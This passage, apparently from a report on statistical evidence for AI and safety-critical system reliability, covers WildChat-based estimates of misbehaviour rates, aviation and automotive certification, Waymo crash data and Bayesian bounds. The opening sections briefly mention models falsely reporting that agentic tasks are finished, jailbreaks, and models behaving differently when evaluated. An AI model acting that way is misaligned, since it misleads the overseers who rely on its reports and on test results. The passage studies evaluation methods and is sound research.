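A more direct reply is to sample from real use. Developers can do this with their own records, but outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) of OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

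The test worked as follows:

1. Draw about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random.
2. Delete the last answer in each and have a newer OpenAI model write a replacement.
3. Have a language model judge each replacement for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour.
4. Compare the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real conversations with the same model.

Sheahan and Carroll did this for five models. The rates predicted from WildChat differed from the true rates by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of eleven. The true rates covered four orders of magnitude, so WildChat was a fairly good guide to which failures were common and which were rare. Predictions from a model's own deployment data had errors a little over half as large.

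Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. If the judge flags 100 of 100,000 answers, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. If the rate in current use differs by a factor of three, it is about 0.03% or 0.3%, far outside that interval. The interval is correct for WildChat, so most of the gap has to come from differences between WildChat and current use. Without the private data, no one would have known how large the gap was.

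The substitute predicted least accurately in the areas where use had changed most. Six of the 19 categories concern agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools or works through many steps by itself, and prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few involve such tasks.

The study is the strongest evidence here that a random sample from an imperfect frame can be useful. But OpenAI tested its own models against records that outsiders cannot inspect, and the same judge scored both sides of the comparison. If the judge misses a kind of harm in WildChat, it probably misses it in the real conversations too, and the two rates will agree despite the error. The factor of eleven describes past errors for known kinds of failure and may not hold for a new model or a new kind of misbehaviour.

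Real conversations have the advantage of looking less like tests. Sheahan and Carroll say this makes models less likely to behave differently because they are being evaluated.

### Reweighting the results

If a test contains the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct the proportions. Let w_k be the share of real use that belongs to group k, and p_k the failure rate in that group. The overall rate is then

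p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

Stratified sampling uses the same formula, but testers plan for it by drawing a separate random sample from each group. They can then take more items from a rare but dangerous group without distorting the total.

Yu and colleagues apply this idea to Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. For each category of harmful request in a benchmark, they multiply the share of requests that the model failed to refuse by the category's frequency in WildChat.

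| Category | Requests not refused | Share of WildChat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

(The paper prints 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content, but its formula gives the values in the table.) The weights change the priorities because, although the model refused violent requests least often, sexual content would account for most of the unrefused requests in practice.

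The correction works only if the benchmark prompts in each group resemble the real prompts in that group. A benchmark may ask for violent content openly, while users wrap the same request in a story. Weighting corrects the proportion of violent requests but not this difference in how they are phrased. In Meng's terms, weighting helps if it reduces ρ, but it rarely brings ρ down to the level of a random sample, and very unequal weights add variance. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard "effective sample size" accounts for this extra variance but not for any remaining selection bias.

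Matching a sample on known characteristics can still leave it biased. The 2024 election survey was well matched on demographics before the election, but it underrepresented Trump's voters. Chooi used past errors to correct the results. He put the average correlation from the 2016 election into Meng's formula for 2024 and subtracted the predicted error, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share of the vote in each state from 13 points to 5. Chooi warns that this worked because the bias was similar in both elections and might fail if the survey changes.

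A developer could also compare an earlier model's test results with its record in use, and use the difference to adjust the next model's test results. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of feedback between tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and compares it to medicine, where reports of side effects lead to changes in later trials. A developer can't make this adjustment for the first system of its kind, because no earlier model has a record in use.

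### Bounds over a family of distributions

Instead of estimating the difference between testing and use, a tester can assume a limit on it. Blohm and colleagues add the largest permitted change in probability to their bound. Another option is a limit on how much more common any input can become. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in the test distribution, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in testing

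With w = 10, a random test of 3,000 inputs with no failures supports a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. The tester needs about 30,000 inputs with no failures to restore the 0.1% bound. Dutta and colleagues developed a statistical verification method whose guarantees cover a whole family of distributions, using groups of networks they call imprecise neural networks.

Such a bound is more cautious than one for a single distribution, and it makes explicit an assumption that testers usually don't state. But the tester still has to draw at random from a known distribution, so the method doesn't make a convenience sample valid. It also cannot cover inputs that never occur in the test distribution, because w is then infinite. Agentic tasks would be close to this case for a tester who relied on WildChat, and so would a jailbreak invented after the test. The tester cannot tell from the test data whether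 the chosen family is large enough.

### What a convenience sample can still show

A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, even if the test that found it was not chosen at random. The pictures that Jia and Rinard adjusted were not a random sample, but each one that a network mislabelled contradicted a proof. Similarly, a harmful answer that a tester finds with a handwritten prompt refutes the claim that a system never gives one, provided the judge is right that the answer is harmful.

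Sometimes a hand-picked failure also leads to a lower bound on the overall rate. Suppose a tester notices that a model fails on some questions about mixing medicines. Usage records show that such questions make up at least 0.5% of traffic, and a random sample of them shows that the model fails on at least 20%. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, even if nobody has tested the model on anything else.

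An upper bound requires more. It would still hold if the tester could show that the chosen items cause failures at least as often as ordinary use does, since ρ would then be zero or positive. Difficult safety benchmarks probably meet this condition for direct requests for harmful content, but a prompt set that is hard in one respect can be easy in another. For example, a collection of jailbreaks does not test whether a model falsely reports that it has finished a task, which is one of the agentic failures that WildChat predicted badly.

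## Evidence from flight hours and road miles

When an operator counts every failure of a fleet in service, the sample comes from the operational profile, so nobody has to argue that test items resemble the cases met in service. But this record exists only after people have been exposed to the risk, and even a long record can be too short to show a very low failure rate.

### A billion hours without a failure

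Each critical system on a civil airliner is usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is not absurdly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The 10% figure implies about 10⁸ flight hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the fleet's overall risk is higher.

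By the zero-failure bound, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence.

| Systems under test | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1, running continuously | 342,000 years |
| 1,000, running continuously | 342 years |
| 1,000 aircraft, flying nine hours a day | 900 years |

The fleet would accumulate only a thirtieth of these hours in its 30-year life. Even with no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target.

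In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

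A Bayesian calculation doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini start from a prior meant to express complete ignorance and suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for another period as long as the one it has already completed. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running a billion more without failure is about one in a million.

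Software can be more reliable than these results allow a tester to establish before release. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that reliability came from years of use in many places.

### Debugging and redundancy

Engineers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, and a reliability growth model can extrapolate from the resulting improvement. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After the 40th failure, 6,380 time units into testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold.

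The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can show that it didn't.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But different programmers can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli suppose that shared mistakes cause joint failures at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A tester could then run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

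Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Those programs were fairly unreliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and the same experiment on highly reliable programs would take centuries.

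### The 275 million miles

Fatal road crashes are far more common than catastrophic failures of aircraft software, so road testing might seem more promising. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving it would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

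2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a bound at that level takes less than four million clean miles.

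Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety against fatal crashes by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

Google's project became Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities. Waymo's public crash data page, *Safety Impact*, reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, so the fleet added about 100 million miles in six months.

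The fleet has therefore nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's distance, but with paying passengers on public roads rather than in tests before release. That distance, 275 million miles, is sufficient only if nobody has died. With one death the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor standard for this fleet, since it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on fatalities and does not report them separately.

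### Waymo's crash record

For less rare outcomes, Waymo compares its crash rates with a human benchmark, the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash in the same areas. It takes its own crashes from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The table shows numbers of crashes, calculated from the published rates and percentages for all cities.

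| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts with the exact Poisson method, the counterpart of Clopper–Pearson for events per mile. They treat the human rate as known, which leaves out little sampling error because that rate is based on billions of miles. Waymo shows that the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the smaller fleet.

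The methods come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer figures, from almost five times the mileage, are 95% fewer serious injuries and 93% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

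Some of the results for individual cities are still inconclusive. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 15% chance of having none. The Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence, because about ten such crashes were expected there and none were observed.

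The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human rate, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. The 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment did not differ significantly from the 13 expected at the human rate.

### Objections to the human benchmark

The most common objection is that the benchmark is too easy, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and driven by software. A city choosing between taxi services might prefer a comparison with sober professional drivers.

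Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data address the objection about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only recent models with modern driver assistance, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The comparison with professional drivers is less settled. Waymo says there are no public data on them for a wide range of outcomes, although Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

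People also fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate is national and may not fit each city. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figures for serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments don't include this adjustment.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, usually in a collision with a vehicle outside the fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

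### Routes and weather

Driverless taxis operate in selected cities with little snow, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven little. Waymo responds that its human benchmark comes from the same counties and road types. The company also weights each part of a city by the miles its cars drive there.

This correction is important because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. With a single national rate, the result would depend heavily on where the company operated. The correction does not account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so the remaining bias depends on when the taxis drive compared with everyone else.

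*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles from all reporting companies with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they make up a smaller share of the total. Waymo's rates imply this pattern, and the study supports it. The study can't confirm the size of the reduction, however, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

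None of these comparisons extends to a city with heavy snow, because an operating record samples only the conditions a system has already worked in. Expanding the service changes the mix of conditions.

### Software changes

Waymo's totals combine all the software versions it has used without a driver. A new version could be worse than its predecessors, and the earlier miles would hide the difference. Waymo replies that researchers who study safety features such as automatic braking routinely combine data from different versions and even different manufacturers. Splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part. Waymo relies on a separate process to approve new releases before deployment.

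The objection is more serious for rarer outcomes. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove almost four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, so if a new version on every car had only two or three, one week would be enough to show an improvement. For serious injuries, the fleet would need about 14 million miles, or nearly four weeks, without one such crash. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, which would take well over a year, even if nobody died. If the company updates its software more often than that, no single version will drive enough miles to provide its own evidence on fatal crashes.

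Pooled data is therefore reasonable evidence about the service as a whole but weak evidence about the latest release. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to safety-critical programs, where there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do.

### Adding a partial prior belief

Simulations and checks of a car's safety systems give developers some knowledge of it before its first mile on public roads. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a full prior distribution for the failure rate, and few engineers could defend every detail of one. Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference so that engineers would need to specify only part of the prior.

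*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the method to cars. The assessor states a goal g for the failure rate per mile and a probability θ that the car already meets it. Many prior distributions are consistent with g and θ, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than g.

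After n miles without a failure, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For small rates, the number of clean miles needed to reach confidence c is approximately

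n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − g)

Suppose that p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and that the goal g is a tenth of it. For 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Prior probability θ that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure formula, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles. A strong prior belief greatly reduces the driving required, but a weak one increases it, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor left unspecified. The confidence here is a Bayesian probability, so the two distances measure slightly different things. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise compares prior probabilities of 10% and 90% and concludes that a high prior could make the required testing feasible.

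The last row of the table shows that an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road evidence. This is dangerous if the prior rests only on optimism. To justify the prior, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes starting with the fraction of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, later proved to be as good as claimed.

Littlewood and Strigini had shown that such a history usually supports little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the assessor started with no knowledge of its success rate, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A θ of 90% therefore requires eight successes in eight uses. In the example, showing that even one earlier system met the goal would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death.

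The method also handles failures, but the assessor must then state the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. If this is a hundredth of the human rate and a death occurs during the 76 million miles in the example, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 17%. If the assessor allowed a failure rate of zero, the confidence would drop to zero, because the worst prior could put all of θ on cars that never fail, and a single death rules those out.

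*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that road miles count as evidence only if the car ran the same version of the software throughout. A company that changes its software has to start counting miles again or argue that the change made no difference to safety.

### A proof about driving decisions

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed to avoid most of this mileage by proving that a car drives safely. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they assumed that the public would accept at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. They estimated that validation would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and that every software change would require a new test of the same size.

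Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns rules of careful driving into formulas. The simplest concerns the distance to the car ahead. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The model assumes that:

- the front car brakes no harder than b_max;
- the rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and speeds up by at most a during that time;
- the rear car then brakes at least as hard as b_min.

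The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres.

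Similar rules cover sideways movement, right of way and places where a driver can't see far enough. For each dangerous situation, the model prescribes a response, such as braking at b_min or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over time that a car that always responds correctly is never to blame for a crash under the model's rules. If all road users followed the rules, there would be no crashes.

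The proof doesn't depend on how often dangerous situations occur, so it needs no mileage or operational profile. It also still holds after a software update, provided the new version obeys the rules. But it does depend on assumed values such as braking rates. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance is 45 metres, and a car following at 40 metres can hit it. On a wet road where the rear car manages only 3 instead of 4, the safe distance is 59 metres. Larger margins would cover these cases, but if the gap grew too large, other cars would constantly cut in.

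Blame is also a narrower standard than safety. Under the model, a car hit from behind has kept the rules, and the other driver is responsible. Waymo's figures include such crashes, and front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. A car could satisfy the proof and still injure people more often than human drivers do, for instance by often braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind it.

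The largest gap is perception. The formulas take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so a car can follow every rule and still run over a pedestrian it failed to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat these errors statistically. They propose taking a majority vote among three sensing systems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and laser scanners. If the systems' errors are approximately independent, they argue, testing each system on about 10⁵ examples can replace testing the combined system on about 10⁹.

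Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption in redundant software. Different sensors probably share fewer faults than three programs written from one specification, but heavy rain can degrade several of them at once. If each example is an hour of driving and two systems fail together once in a million hours, the joint failure rate is a thousand times the 10⁻⁹ target. A test of 10⁵ hours would still have only about a 10% chance of including a joint failure.

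## What certification rules and safety cases accept

Aviation authorities certify airliners without requiring the three billion failure-free hours that would demonstrate a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They apply that limit to each aircraft system as a whole, and judge its software by how the developers built and checked it.

### The aviation scheme

Engineers first work out how each function of the aircraft could fail and classify every failure by its worst effect. The class sets a limit on the system's failure rate and, unless the design includes independent backups, a level for the software. DO-178C, the software standard that American and European authorities recognise, lists objectives for each level. The last column of the table gives the failure-free hours that would demonstrate the limit at 95% confidence.

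| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 30 million |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 300,000 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 3,000 |

Developers do not have to run those hours. Engineers enter failure rates for pumps, sensors and other hardware in the safety calculation, but none for software. DO-178C, published by RTCA, warns that meeting a level's objectives does not give the software a failure rate. The developer has to write down requirements, trace the code to them, derive tests from them and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Experts judged that 71 such objectives are enough for a system with a limit of 10⁻⁹, and decades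 of service have supported that judgement.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The method has to be sound, and the developer has to justify every assumption behind the proof. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about the code can't show how the processor will behave. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for parts of the A380's software.

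Levy and Perl cite the scheme's record as a model for AI regulation, saying that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading, and the software's requirements allowed it to rely on that sensor alone. The fault was in the specification, so neither DO-178C's tests nor a proof would necessarily have found it.

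### What aviation authorities ask of a neural network

Much of DO-178C loses its meaning when a program learns its behaviour from data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Coverage measurements also become useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

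The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has introduced "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model. The developer first defines an operational design domain, the ranges of conditions in which the model is meant to work, and then collects data to match it. One objective is to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, that is, on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data.

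Such a bound can be much looser than an aviation target requires. With 10,000 independent test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a flight hour contained ten independent decisions and any wrong decision caused a major failure, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow one error in a million decisions. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million tests without an error.

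In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, EASA lists simple random, stratified and other methods of sampling data, and makes the applicant responsible for a complete and representative sample. Applicants may fill gaps with synthetic data or with rotated and cropped copies of existing pictures. This helps coverage, but copies of one picture are not independent draws. For less critical uses, the agency might accept some overlap between training and test data, although a model usually does better on examples it was trained on.

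European and American regulators are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at Levels A or B, and none that continues to learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is Level D because the pilot can ignore the advice.

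SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing an industry standard with the same limits. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only models trained offline on labelled data, up to Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is much closer to a tolerated failure rate than anything in DO-178C.

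The ceiling at Level C also makes direct testing practical. A hundred copies of a system can run 300,000 hours in about four months, so testers could check a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour if the test conditions match the operational profile.

Neither EASA nor the draft standard requires a particular kind of evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. It concluded that formal methods can help meet several stability and robustness objectives. The network's estimates inform maintenance on the ground, so an error is less urgent than one in flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods satisfy the objectives, so an applicant has to agree on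 these with the authority.

In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it had published a third issue of the concept paper for comment in June. It said the evidence it expects includes tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and monitoring after release for falling performance and changes in the data. The paper contains no failure rate for a model.

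### Cars and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers guidance on AI components. It builds on two older standards, one for faults in electronics and software and one for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms aren't good enough. The developer derives the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manages the data to meet them, and assembles the results into an assurance argument. Like EASA, ISO leaves the choice of evidence to the developer, and it sets no universal failure rate for a pedestrian detector.

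The EU AI Act covers many more uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach and maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers have to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but lets them choose the numbers. They must also judge the residual risk acceptable. Neither article specifies whether a 1% error threshold applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of a confidence interval, and the difference can be large for a small test. One error in 100 tests gives an observed rate of 1% but a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.7%.

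These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Article 15 of the Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for this purpose.

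### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's April 2026 proposal, a public authority fixes a tolerated failure rate δ and a set of perturbations ε that the system has to withstand. In the second, the developer runs RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate robustness by fitting a normal curve to the network's scores. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ. After a significant update, the developer repeats the second stage with the same δ and ε.

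This division of labour is sensible because engineers cannot calculate how many deaths a society should accept, and a limit fixed in advance stops a developer from choosing one that its system happens to meet. Outside assessors could also repeat the test without access to the network's weights.

Their example is an emergency braking system with a camera. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, as in aviation, and divide this risk among three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. Each kind has a weight ω for how often it occurs, and the weighted failure rates must satisfy

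ω₁p₁ + ω₂p₂ + ω₃p₃ ≤ δ

Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1 and its p can be at most 10⁻⁹. If glare occurred 1% of the time, its p could reach 10⁻⁷ only if the other two disturbances caused no failures.

Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance for δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. For a margin as wide as δ, it is

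n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a thousand pictures a second, this would take 73 million years. Even then the system would pass only if its estimated failure rate were zero, since the margin alone uses up all of δ. The zero-failure formula needs far fewer samples:

n = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹

That would take 53 days at the same speed, which is feasible for artificial noise on one photograph. To support a claim about pedestrians in general, however, the developer would need 4.6 billion independent pictures of them.

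The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the test measures failures per perturbed picture. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if one error were enough to cause an accident, the limit per picture would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the brakes failed only after a long run of errors, a much higher rate might be acceptable. The acceptable rate depends on how errors in consecutive pictures are related, which neither RoMA nor gRoMA measures.

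A more basic gap is that gRoMA samples only pictures that the network already labels correctly. A system whose network misses 1% of pedestrians in perfectly clear pictures could therefore still receive a certificate for 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl report no network, sample or failure rate for the braking system. They call the example a proof of concept and leave a full test on a real system to future work. They also list the normality assumption as a threat to their method and accept that the certificate has no formal guarantee without it. One of their remedies is to look for a narrower set of perturbations in which the scores pass the normality test, and to mark the rest as uncertified. In the first stage, the authority was supposed to set ε according to road conditions. The remedy weakens that stage because the developer would be changing ε after seeing the data.

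The first stage does not depend on RoMA. An authority that set δ at 0.01% could accept 46,050 independent tests without a failure, which give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below δ without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a probability of imperfection

To reach much lower rates, an engineer has to combine testing with another kind of evidence. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how a proof could contribute to a numerical estimate of failure. They considered a safety system with two channels, either of which is enough to prevent an accident, such as two independent ways to shut down a nuclear reactor. Testers can estimate the failure rate of channel A, which is complex. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service.

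Let p be the probability that A fails when the plant needs it, and let π be the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system's failure probability is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B contains a fault is settled before any emergency occurs, so it does not depend on which emergency occurs. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

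probability of system failure ≤ p × π

Two failure rates do not multiply in this way, because, as with redundant programs, one unusually difficult emergency can defeat both channels.

Suppose A passes 30,000 independent test emergencies, so that p is at most 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. If π is one in 1,000, the bound for the system is 10⁻⁷. Testing the whole system to that level would take 30 million emergencies without a failure.

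A proof makes it plausible that the simple channel is perfect, but π, the probability that it is imperfect, must also account for errors in the specification, the verifier and the hardware. No test measures π directly. A record of earlier simple channels could help estimate it, but by Littlewood and Strigini's rule for records without failures, a π of one in 1,000 requires 998 successes. Eight successes give a π of one in ten, so the proof improves the bound on the system's failure probability only by a factor of ten.

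The multiplication also assumes that the true values of p and π are known. An assessor is uncertain about both, and the doubts may be connected, for instance if the same people wrote the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a cautious correction. The assessor sets aside a probability C that both channels are useless, which gives

C + (1 − C) × p × π

If C is one in 100,000, the result rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵. A small shared doubt can therefore remove almost all the benefit of the second channel. A channel that monitors a moving vehicle also adds a risk, because stopping a car or disconnecting an autopilot unnecessarily can cause an accident.

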